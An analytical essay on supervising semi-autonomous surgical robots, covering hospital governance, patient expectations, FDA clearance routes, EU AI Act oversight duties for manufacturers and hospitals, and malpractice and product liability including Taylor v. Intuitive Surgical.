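### What a hospital has to decide

*Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* (George, 2026) focuses on hospital management. It describes a community hospital with a well-trained surgical team and a robot that can suture and identify tissue under supervision. During an operation, the robot misidentifies some tissue. The hospital then has three problems that good surgeons alone would not solve: it has no policy on which autonomous functions staff may switch on, no record of who approved the one used here, and no route for reporting the error to the manufacturer's engineers.

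He proposes a robotics committee with the authority to decide which levels of autonomy are acceptable for which procedures and who approves software updates that change the robot's behaviour. An "automation safety officer" would watch for anomalies and manage those updates. After an update, the committee could suspend shared supervision until the hospital had new data.

George grades hospitals as reactive, operational, strategic or adaptive in six areas, including governance, staffing and risk management. A reactive hospital has no standing committee, and an operational one has a committee, but departments may be able to overrule it. He argues that hospitals need to be adaptive in all six areas before they can safely use robots at level 3 or above.

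This threshold is hard to apply. George describes most commercial systems as level 0 or 1, with some approaching level 2, but Lee and colleagues had already found three cleared robots at level 3. Read literally, his framework would require a hospital to reach the highest grade in finance and data management before using a hair transplant robot. He presents the framework as a set of ideas for researchers to test, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals with higher grades injure fewer patients. For his main example of a successful committee, at Henry Ford Health System, he cites business results: better use of the robots and less dependence on vendors.

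A more practical start is for a hospital to define "immediately available" as a time limit. For each step of an operation, it could estimate how long the patient can safely wait and require a surgeon to be at the patient's side, gowned and informed, within that time. If the team can tolerate 300 ml of blood loss and the patient is bleeding at 100 ml a minute, the limit is three minutes. The hospital could then call surgeons without warning during drills, time their arrival, and stop allowing supervision from any location from which they arrive late.

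### What patients expect

Patients' expectations about the surgeon's presence are more definite than most of the rules. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 people who had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present, even when the robot was performing the surgical actions.

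Of the respondents, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but willingness depended on what the robot would control. Fewer than half were highly willing to let it control the instruments, and 14% were highly willing to let it control decisions that could cause a disability. Some feared that surgeons who relied on robots would be unable to take over after a malfunction, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure.

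Unanimity among 50 people is striking but does not prove that every patient agrees. Even in a random sample, 50 out of 50 would be consistent with about 6% of patients disagreeing. The sample was not random, since fewer than one in ten of the people the team approached took part. The interviewers also began by describing the robots and their benefits, which may have made participants more willing to accept them.

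Participants in the interviews described what they expected, but they did not have to choose between real alternatives, such as a remote surgeon next week or a surgeon in the room after a six-month wait. Some saw that robots could help places with few surgeons. One woman, who had travelled four hours to the hospital, liked the idea of having such an operation in her own town.

The findings mean that hospitals seeking consent have to tell patients if the surgeon will be down the corridor or in another city. A patient who hears only that "Dr Smith will supervise the robot" will probably assume that Dr Smith will be in the room. Participants compared learning about a robot's role to learning that a trainee will take part. The College already expects surgeons to tell patients about overlapping operations and about who will do what.

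### Where surgeons are scarce

The case for strict presence rules is that some emergencies require someone to intervene by hand within minutes, and nobody can predict which operations will have one. At the 0.9% conversion rate that Alemzadeh and colleagues collected from hospitals using teleoperated robots, about nine in every 1,000 remotely supervised operations would need someone on site who could finish without the robot.

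But a rule that requires a specialist in every room can leave some patients without an operation. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites an estimated global shortfall of about 143 million operations a year. For someone with a life-threatening condition and no surgeon within reach, a 0.9% risk of losing the use of the robot mid-operation could be well worth taking. The same risk is harder to justify for a knee replacement, because the patient can usually wait or travel.

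Remote supervision may do less for the places with the greatest need than its supporters hope. Surgical robots often cost more than $1 million each, according to Jacobs, and they also need maintenance and a reliable connection. A hospital that cannot recruit a surgeon may be unable to afford any of this. It would also need an anaesthetist and someone who can open the patient and stop bleeding, who in many hospitals would be a surgeon.

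The arrangement makes most sense where a hospital has a general surgeon but lacks a particular specialist. A kidney surgeon in a city could approve the robot's plan and watch the dissection by video while a general surgeon stood beside the patient, ready to clamp the artery. The specialist might eventually cover two such hospitals if each robot could pause safely while the specialist dealt with the other. If both patients bled at once, each would still have a surgeon at the table, but one kidney operation might have to pause until the specialist was free.

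## Oversight duties in device and AI law

A hospital that wants one specialist to cover two robots has to check the terms of the robots' regulatory approval. To win approval, a manufacturer declares what its robot is for, writes instructions, sets out the training users need and tests whether people can operate it safely. Those documents shape how the hospital uses the robot. If a company tested its knee robot only with a surgeon watching every cut, and its instructions say so, a hospital that lets the surgeon leave to supervise a second robot is using the knee robot in a way the company has not tested.

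### How surgical robots reach US hospitals

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. Most surgical robots go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its robot is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Monogram's semi-autonomous knee robot came to market this way. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification. The FDA then creates a new category with conditions, called special controls, that later devices of that type must also meet. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

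A surgical robot cleared by comparison with an older one tends to keep the older robot's supervision arrangements. If the older robot needed a surgeon watching throughout, the new one can rely on the same arrangement, and its manufacturer has little reason to test another. A robot designed to cut while the surgeon is elsewhere would raise new safety questions, which could rule out clearance by this route.

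AquaBeam, a waterjet robot for treating enlarged prostates, illustrates what the FDA can require. The agency granted its De Novo request in December 2017 and wrote the special controls into federal regulations (21 CFR 876.4350). The manufacturer must show in animals that the jet removes the targeted tissue without injuring adjacent tissue, measure how accurately the jet hits its target, and evaluate all adverse events in clinical testing. It must also train physicians, including in how to override or stop the resection.

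Teaching surgeons to stop this robot is therefore a legal condition of selling it. But the special controls don't limit how long a stop may take or require anyone to measure how often surgeons notice that one is needed. The main clinical evidence was a randomised trial in 181 men, which tested the robot and its surgeons together. A low complication rate in such a trial could mean that the jet rarely strays, or that attentive surgeons stop it in time. A hospital needs to know which explanation is correct if it plans to supervise the robot less closely than the trial surgeons did.

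### Human-factors testing

The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, explains how a company should test a device with the people who will use it. The company first identifies the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. For a bone-milling robot, these would include confirming the registration and pressing stop. Typical users then receive the same kind of training that customers will get and perform the tasks in realistic surroundings. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, so the test of a robot that both surgeons and technicians operate should include at least 15 of each.

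A test with 15 people is enough to expose common problems. A mistake that one user in ten makes will appear at least once in about 79% of such tests, compared with 26% for a mistake that one in 50 makes. Even if all 15 surgeons notice a planted fault, the true miss rate could be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

Timing is a bigger weakness, because participants know they are in a test and may meet the fault within an hour of starting. A short test can therefore show that surgeons can respond to a fault, but not that they will still be watching for one in their two-hundredth operation. A manufacturer could get better evidence of sustained attention by testing surgeons who have already used the robot for months.

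### When the software changes

A company normally needs a new clearance before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software, which a company may want to retrain often. Since late 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The company can then make those changes without another application.

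These plans save time, but they can leave the supervisor with out-of-date expectations. For example, surgeons who have learned that a robot pauses before difficult cuts may rely on the pause as a cue to look closely. Retraining might make the robot more accurate and make it pause less often, so surgeons would get that cue less often. A company should therefore repeat its tests with people, as well as its accuracy tests, whenever an update changes either what the supervisor sees or when the robot asks for help.

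### Where the FDA's power ends

The FDA regulates devices and leaves medical practice largely to the states. Federal law protects a doctor's freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. A surgeon can therefore use a robot for an operation that its clearance does not mention, although the company may not promote that use. The FDA can restrict a device to users with particular training if it decides that safe use depends on that training, but it does not set hospital staffing. A hospital that assigned one surgeon to oversee two robots at once, against the manufacturer's instructions, would be more likely to face action from its insurers, the state or a patient's lawyer than from the FDA.

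### Do levels of autonomy have legal force?

Levels of autonomy have no legal force in the United States. The FDA classifies devices by intended use and risk, and Lee and colleagues assigned the autonomy levels afterwards by reading the filings. No federal staffing rule changes when a robot moves from level 2 to level 3.

Technical standards come closer to a working definition. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 80601-2-77, a safety standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment. It adds to the general standard for electrical medical equipment and addresses hazards such as unintended movement. A separate technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1, covers medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy" and divides autonomy into four functions that a person or a machine can perform: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it.

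With the TSolution One knee robot, the software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it by accepting it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the cutting. A hospital can learn much more about the surgeon's job from this breakdown than from the label "level 3". The technical report is only guidance. Even the safety standard is voluntary unless a law or regulator makes it binding, though manufacturers usually follow such standards because regulators accept compliance as evidence of safety.

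Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use, so the makers of a more autonomous robot may have to provide for stronger oversight. However, the Act contains no numbered scale of autonomy, and a robot's level does not determine whether Article 14 applies to it.

### Which robots the AI Act covers

The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law as the EU amended it in July 2026. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is the device or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices meet this test. A robot that cuts bone needs an independent assessment, so its classification depends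 on whether it contains AI.

It is unclear whether some existing surgical robots count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A robot that mills a path the surgeon has drawn, using only rules that engineers wrote, may not meet this definition. A system like ArthroCut almost certainly would, because a trained model generates its cutting commands. Article 14, which requires human oversight, could therefore cover only one of two robots that make the same cuts under a surgeon's supervision.

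The 2026 amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Surgical scheduling software would probably no longer count, but software that recommends accepting a registration should still count even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience, because a wrong recommendation could put the saw in the wrong place.

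Under the political agreement of May 2026, the high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the makers of surgical robots or the hospitals that use them.

### Article 14 applied to a bone-cutting robot

Article 14 requires the manufacturer (the "provider") to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer can build safeguards into the robot, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The person in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

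The first is to understand the robot's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies. Training can largely provide the understanding. A surgeon can learn in an afternoon that the screen will show the saw on its planned line even if the registration is wrong. Monitoring is harder, because although surgeons can reasonably be expected to notice a tool visibly leaving its path while they are looking at it, the studies of anaesthetists and of automated systems give little reason to expect them to stay attentive over many uneventful operations.

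The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A manufacturer could meet the literal wording with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course. But the 2010 review of complacency and bias found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so the manufacturer could comply without making anyone safer. A better design would have surgeons record their own judgement of the registration before the software shows its recommendation. They would then have no advice to follow when making that judgement, though some might still change their minds afterwards.

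The evidence is most discouraging for the requirement to interpret the robot's output correctly. In the Johns Hopkins experiments, people misjudged many registrations on X-ray images, even with extra marks on the display or advice from software. Those participants were not experienced surgeons, but a manufacturer that relies on surgeons to judge such images should have to show that surgeons do much better. In knee replacement, surgeons can use the easier check with a tracked probe. A manufacturer could probably meet the requirement for a knee robot by preventing it from cutting until the surgeon has completed that check at several well-separated points.

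The Act requires stricter checks on some other systems. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, two competent people must usually verify it separately. The Act has no equivalent rule for surgical registration, even though an error there can injure a patient within minutes.

The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A surgeon can easily reject a plan on the screen, and can override the robot by stopping it and finishing the cuts by hand. Finishing by hand works only while surgeons keep their manual skills, which no design feature can guarantee. The surgeon cannot reverse a cut once the saw has removed the bone. For this robot, the power to override protects the patient mainly before the cut, so approving the plan deserves more of the surgeon's time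 than watching the robot.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or press a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. This requirement suits bone-cutting robots well because they can usually pause safely. An engineer can test the stop function precisely by measuring how far the tool travels after someone presses the button. The Act sets no maximum distance, but a few extra millimetres that may be harmless in the middle of the bone may be serious near its back edge, where an artery runs behind the knee.

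Of the five duties, stopping the system and overriding it before the cut look achievable now. Interpreting its output looks achievable where the surgeon has an independent measurement to compare with the screen. Sustaining monitoring and resisting over-reliance are the weak points, and both depend on how people behave over months of use.

### Is it enough to make oversight possible?

A manufacturer could argue that it is not responsible for these weak points. Article 14 requires it to supply a robot that *enables* people to monitor and intervene, and a clear screen and a working stop button do that whether or not the surgeon pays attention.

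Other parts of the Act make that argument hard to defend. The Act requires oversight to reduce risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from correct use, and it defines such misuse to include what results from foreseeable human behaviour. After 75 years of vigilance research, it is highly foreseeable that a surgeon's attention will wander while a reliable robot works, and an instruction to watch continuously would not remove that risk.

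Article 9 also requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and the testing must ensure compliance with the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14. Under a strict reading, a manufacturer that relies on surgeons to catch registration errors would have to state what share they must catch and measure whether they do. A looser reading would let the manufacturer test only the robot. Regulators and courts have not yet chosen between these readings for surgical robots, and the official standards that would normally settle such details are not ready. Taylor Wessing gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay to 2028.

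Marketing could matter too, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the company's promotional material and statements. A company that advertises a robot as "fully autonomous" while its instructions require constant supervision would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee surgeons supervising the robot less closely.

### What Article 26 requires of hospitals

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" under the Act. Article 26 requires it to follow the manufacturer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

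Authority is easy to check, since a technician who has to ask the surgeon before stopping the robot does not have it. Competence depends on the oversight task, and a technician may be competent to stop a saw but not to correct its path. "Support" is vaguer, but a hospital that expects the supervising surgeon to answer calls during cutting would struggle to show that it had provided it. The 2026 amendments kept the duty to choose a competent overseer but softened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

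Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources for carrying out the oversight measures the manufacturer has specified, and it sets no supervision ratio. If the instructions require one surgeon to watch each robot throughout, a hospital that assigns two robots to a surgeon would breach the Act. Instructions that require only "appropriate supervision" leave most of the decision to the hospital. The manufacturer's wording could therefore influence how many patients one surgeon covers more than anything else in EU law does, and a company competing for customers has some incentive to keep that wording loose.

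The hospital must also monitor the robot in use. If it has reason to think that using the robot as instructed may present a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A hospital might have such reason before anyone is hurt, for example if it plants test faults and its surgeons keep missing them. After a serious incident, the hospital must notify the manufacturer immediately, and then the authorities.

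Hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough to investigate a severed artery, but too short to investigate a knee implant that loosens after five years because the robot cut the bone at a slight angle.

### The fight over two sets of rules

Medical robots have to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In *AI Act deal lands*, MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that this law already sets rigorous safety and performance requirements. In its view, applying the AI Act as well adds complexity and cost and could delay patients' access to new technology, without raising the standard of safety.

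MedTech Europe wanted the bodies that already assess medical devices to check the AI requirements under device law alone. The European Parliament backed this approach, which MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* would have kept safeguards such as human oversight and logging intact. The Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules and prevailed in the May agreement. The EU adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744.

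Manufacturers may be spared some duplicate duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already provides equal or better protection. It can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, provided that overall protection does not fall. These include Article 14 on oversight but not Article 26, which sets out hospitals' duties, so the Commission cannot use this power to relieve hospitals of them.

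A second proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025, would revise the device regulations and, according to the European Parliament (2025), aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers. It would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a handful of the amended Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Surgical robots would still be classed as high-risk, but most of the duties attached to that classification would no longer apply directly.

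Under the amended text, manufacturers of products moved to Section B would not have to comply with Articles 8 to 15 unless lawmakers write those requirements into device law separately. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states that manufacturers would still have to comply with these articles. The paper also reports widespread confusion among manufacturers, some of whom said they had abandoned work on the AI Act.

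The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. It has a stake in stricter checks because some of its members earn money by assessing medical devices. The Council reached a political agreement on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. If they approve the move before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to a surgical robot.

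Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, written by three academics and published in March 2026, opposes Parliament's earlier attempt at the same change on patient-safety grounds. It argues that device law focuses on manufacturers and places no comparable duties on the hospitals that use AI. It adds that rewriting the AI Act's safeguards into device law would depend on later legislation, with no guarantee of when that would arrive or what it would contain.

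Industry's case is reasonable for manufacturers' duties, since documenting a stop button under two laws does not make it safer. But the AI Act already removes some of the duplication by letting manufacturers keep a single set of technical documentation and build the AI tests into their existing procedures. Device law also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, although it has nothing as specific as the list in Article 14 of the AI Act.

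The reply is much more convincing about hospitals. Many failures of supervision happen after the sale, when a hospital chooses who watches the robot and what else that person has to do. National law addresses part of this problem. Germany, for instance, allows only people with suitable training or experience to operate medical devices. But such rules differ between countries, and a general training requirement does not give a technician the authority to stop a robot. Lawmakers could accommodate much of both sides' arguments by putting the manufacturer's duties in device law and keeping Article 26 for hospitals.

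The choice will also affect patients who sue, because the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements.

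## Liability: who pays when a supervised robot injures a patient

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Several parties can be liable for the same injury, and the patient has to prove something different against each.

A robot is removing a kidney tumour under a surgeon's supervision. The hospital has also asked the surgeon to watch a second robot, operating next door, on another screen. While the surgeon is watching it, the first robot's tool leaves its approved path and moves at 2 mm per second towards an artery 6 mm away. It cuts the artery after 3 seconds. The surgeon stops the robot after 5 seconds, opens the patient and controls the bleeding, but has to remove the kidney. The patient's other kidney is weak, so the patient now needs dialysis. Medical care, lost earnings and pain come to $1 million.

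### The surgeon's negligence

*Medical malpractice in robotic surgery* (De Ravin, Sell and colleagues, 2022) lists four things a patient must prove in a malpractice claim: the surgeon owed a professional duty, breached it by falling below the standard of care, caused an injury through that breach, and the injury led to losses. A surgeon supervising an operation clearly owes the patient a duty, and the need for dialysis establishes a loss. The parties would therefore argue about whether the surgeon breached that duty and what the breach caused.

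Whether the surgeon breached the duty depends on what a reasonably competent supervisor would have noticed and done. Five seconds is not obviously negligent, since trainee anaesthetists in Loeb's experiment took a minute on average to notice an abnormal value on a monitor. But a competent surgeon might have refused the second robot, or paused it while the first was cutting near an artery. The surgeon's worst mistake may have been agreeing, before the operation began, to watch both rooms. Expert witnesses would compare that decision with the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy, and perhaps with billing rules on when a surgeon must be present, which can serve as evidence of the standard of care.

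Causation is often harder to prove. MDedge discusses a patient who developed a fistula, an abnormal opening between organs, after robotic surgery, and suggests that causation might be the hardest part of the claim. The patient would need an expert to testify that poor surgery or follow-up caused the fistula or made it more likely.

The patient in the invented case has better evidence, because the robot's log records when the tool strayed and when the surgeon stopped it. A supervisor who noticed the error within 1 second, reached the control in 0.7 seconds and took another 0.5 seconds to halt the tool would have stopped it 1.6 mm short of the artery. A supervisor who first spent 1.5 seconds working out what was wrong would have been too late. The patient must therefore persuade the court that a competent supervisor stops the robot before investigating.

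US courts generally ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose attentive supervisors take an average of 2.5 seconds to stop the tool, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. About 84% of them would have stopped it within 3 seconds, so the patient would probably prove causation. If the artery had been only 4.8 mm away, about 42% would have stopped in time, and the claim for the cut itself would usually fail, however careless the surgeon had been. Some states would award partial damages for the lost chance. The patient could also claim for any extra damage the tool did between cutting the artery and stopping.

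An inattentive supervisor may be less liable if the robot moved too fast for anyone to have prevented the injury. The patient would then have a stronger case against the manufacturer for designing a robot that relies on a person to stop it.

### The hospital's liability

A hospital that employs the surgeon normally has to pay for the surgeon's negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. But many US surgeons are independent contractors, and a hospital is usually not liable for their negligence unless the patient reasonably believed they worked for the hospital.

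The hospital can also be liable for its own decisions. In *Pedroza v. Bryant* (1984), the Washington Supreme Court adopted the doctrine of corporate negligence, which makes a hospital responsible for the competence of its medical staff. Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, recounts the reasoning that hospitals are well placed to monitor and control their doctors, and that liability gives them a financial incentive to make sure those doctors are competent.

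In a claim over staffing, the patient would have to prove that a reasonable hospital would not have given this surgeon two robots to watch, and that a surgeon watching only one would probably have stopped the tool in time. Useful evidence would include the rota, any complaints from surgeons about it, and logs of previous late stops. If the hospital had tested the arrangement and found no late responses, it would have a serious defence. If it had never measured response times, it would have to explain why it thought one surgeon was enough.

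This claim can succeed even if the surgeon did nothing wrong. Five seconds might be as fast as any competent surgeon could manage while watching two screens, in which case the fault lies in assigning the surgeon both screens.

The patient might also challenge the hospital's credentialing, its process for deciding which procedures each surgeon may perform. Years of removing kidney tumours by hand do not show that a surgeon can supervise a robot, let alone two. To win on this ground, the patient would have to prove that proper credentialing would have kept the surgeon out of the role or required further training, and that either step would probably have prevented the injury.

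Courts can divide responsibility among several defendants. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the 2026 review of robotic-surgery claims, lists a 2022 case in which a patient died of sepsis after a robotic hysterectomy and a missed bowel leak. The $1.2 million verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

The rules for collecting such an award vary between states. If each defendant owes only its own share, an insolvent staffing agency would leave the family $480,000 short. If the defendants are jointly liable, the family can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which must then recover the other shares. The split is a poor guide to how a court would treat a hospital that had asked one surgeon to watch two robots, because the deciding issue in this case was a missed leak.

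### The manufacturer's liability

A patient who claims that a robot's design is defective usually has to show more than that the robot caused an injury. Courts in many US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In the invented case, the patient could propose a robot that slows to 1 mm per second near arteries. The tool would then have travelled 5 mm in the five seconds the surgeon took to respond, and would have stopped 1 mm short of the artery. Slowing down for the last 20 mm would add 10 seconds to each approach, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the change was impractical.

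The manufacturer might reply that the slower robot would also fail if its map of the artery was wrong. The patient could then propose an eye tracker, like the one on the experimental pedicle-screw robot, that would pause the tool whenever the supervisor looked away. The tracker would not depend on the map.

US federal law blocks some of these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design or labelling of devices that had gone through premarket approval. Most surgical robots have 510(k) clearance instead, which generally leaves patients free to sue.

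A patient can also argue that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer normally satisfies its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is expected to weigh the risks and explain them. Yeary (2017), on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies, describes this rule as basic drug and device liability law.

The rule suits drugs, because the doctor decides whether to prescribe them, but it suits staffing risks less well. If the manufacturer told only the surgeon that each robot needs its own supervisor, the person who wrote the hospital's rota might never have seen the warning.

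### *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

The Washington Supreme Court addressed a similar gap in 2017. In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to operate on Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer, at Harrison Medical Center. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both supervised by a proctor. Taylor's operation was his first with the robot without a proctor.

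Intuitive Surgical, the robot's manufacturer, recommended that surgeons starting to work unsupervised choose simple cases. It advised against prostate surgery on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with previous lower abdominal operations. It also warned that the patient should lie steeply tilted with the head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply.

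During the operation, Bildsten found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and another surgeon repaired the tear. Taylor suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and infection. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

Taylor sued, and after he died his wife Josette continued the case. The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital all settled before trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the trial judge had not instructed the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The Supreme Court held that this was an error, threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial, without finding Intuitive liable.

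Owens, writing for the majority, based Intuitive's duty to warn the hospital on a state law that requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the product, so it was entitled to the warnings. The learned-intermediary rule did not remove this duty because doctors have a duty to pass warnings to patients, but not to the hospital.

The hospital also needed the information to decide who could use the robot. Harrison let surgeons operate independently after two proctored procedures, while two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons became confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

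The court also ruled that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings, so the patient would have to prove that the warnings were inadequate but not that Intuitive had been careless. Some medical products with unavoidable risks are exempt from strict liability, but the court held that a manufacturer cannot use this exemption if it failed to give proper warnings.

In one part of the ruling that favoured manufacturers, the court allowed a jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", which would relieve Intuitive of liability. Washington courts permit this defence when a manufacturer gave warnings and did not foresee that the user would disregard them, and Bildsten had ignored specific warnings.

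Justice Madsen dissented. She agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but thought only the hospital could sue over a breach of that duty. In her view, the Taylors had already settled their claim over the hospital's credentialing and could not recover from Intuitive for the same failure.

Lawyers writing for manufacturers were hostile to the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called it "significant and unwarranted". Yeary complained that the court cited no precedent for a separate duty to hospitals. Morrison Foerster's *Expanding Duties, Eroding Protections* described the case as an outlier that states following traditional principles were unlikely to adopt. The ruling rests on a Washington statute, so a patient in another state could not rely on it.

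The majority's reasoning nevertheless applies more strongly to supervised autonomy than to Taylor's operation. Bildsten knew about Taylor's weight and previous operations, and could have acted on the warnings himself. But a surgeon warned against watching two robots may have no control over the rota. In the invented case, a warning to the hospital could have changed the decision that left the surgeon looking at the wrong screen.

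The patient would still have to prove that the hospital would have followed a warning. A missing warning made no difference if managers already knew that the robot needed a dedicated supervisor and still assigned one supervisor to two rooms.

### Claims over teleoperated robots

The 2026 review presents figures from De Ravin and colleagues, who searched the Westlaw legal database for trials and settlements reported between 2006 and August 2021. They found 61 US malpractice cases. Of those from 2014 to 2021, 77.8% ended in defence verdicts. The average payment was $1,251,274.

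| | 2006–2013 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16 | 45 |
| Defence verdicts | 11 (68.8%) | 35 (77.8%) |
| Plaintiff verdicts | 5 | 4 |
| Settlements | 0 | 6 |
| Average payment | $2,463,205 | $1,251,274 |
| Alleged negligent surgery | 12 | 37 |
| Alleged lack of informed consent | 3 | 14 |
| Alleged training deficiencies | 4 | 2 |
| Alleged negligent credentialing | 2 | 1 |

The review misreports some of the original study's figures. The average payment of $1,251,274 applies only to the later period, and including the five earlier payments raises it to about $1.59 million. The review also attributes 169 allegations to all 61 cases, although they come from only the 45 later ones.

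Claims rose from 16 to 45, an increase of 181%, although both papers state that the rise was more than 250%. This does not mean that robotic surgery became more likely to lead to a claim, because surgeons were using robots far more often. De Ravin and colleagues cite an analysis of one state in which robot-assisted general surgery increased more than eightfold between 2012 and 2018.

The original study reports 13 payments in the later period, but its four plaintiff verdicts and six settlements add up to only ten. The average is a poor guide to a typical payment. De Ravin and colleagues appear to report two payments of $5,008,922 each, both for deaths. If there were 13 payments, those two made up about 62% of the money, and the other 11 averaged about $570,000.

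The 77.8% share of defence verdicts does not show how many injured patients have weak claims. According to MDedge, legal databases leave out many cases that patients settle or abandon early. Defendants have good reason to settle the strongest claims before trial, so the cases that reach a verdict may be unusually favourable to them.

*Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* describes a search of the Bloomberg Law database that found 123 robotic-surgery claims between 2000 and 2017. Only two cited device failure, and 30% came in the robot's first year of availability. This pattern fits the view that inexperience causes many injuries, but patients may also avoid blaming the device because a technical fault is expensive to prove.

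Two settlements in the 2026 review are closer to the invented case. In one, a robot's arm reportedly moved spontaneously during gallbladder surgery and tore the patient's liver. The claim alleged device malfunction and improper use, and settled for $700,000. In the other, a patient bled from an injured vessel during robotic kidney surgery. The claim alleged negligent surgery and failure to convert to another technique, and settled for about $1.5 million. Settlements set no precedent, so neither shows how a court would divide responsibility between a surgeon and a robot.

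### When the robot chooses the movement

In these cases, a surgeon was controlling the instruments. If a teleoperated tool cuts an artery and nothing has malfunctioned, the surgeon made the cut, and the patient can ask whether a competent surgeon would have moved that way. When a surgeon supervises an autonomous robot, the surgeon's mistake is usually a failure to act, such as failing to reject a bad plan, missing a registration error or stopping the robot too late.

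The patient therefore needs different evidence, such as records of the plan, the registration, the tool's position and the surgeon's attention, which could decide the case. A log of the surgeon's hand movements would be useless. In the hypothetical case, a video of the operation shows the artery being cut but not that the surgeon was watching another patient at the time.

Liability also depends on how the robot plans its movements. If it follows a fixed path that the surgeon approved and the path runs through the artery, the surgeon shares responsibility for a mistake that was visible beforehand. If the robot leaves the approved path, as in the invented case, the patient has a straightforward claim that it malfunctioned. A robot that chooses each movement from camera images may cut the artery without departing from any plan. The patient would then have to show that a reasonably safe robot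 should not make that choice, probably by testing the software on similar images or finding similar failures elsewhere.

A manufacturer would probably argue that the surgeon's inattention was a superseding cause, as Intuitive argued about Bildsten's negligence. The argument should be weaker for inattention, because a manufacturer can foresee lapses of attention but may not expect a surgeon to ignore a specific warning about a patient's weight. For example, a manufacturer that relies on a supervisor to stop its robot within 3 seconds should expect that some supervisors will take 5 seconds.

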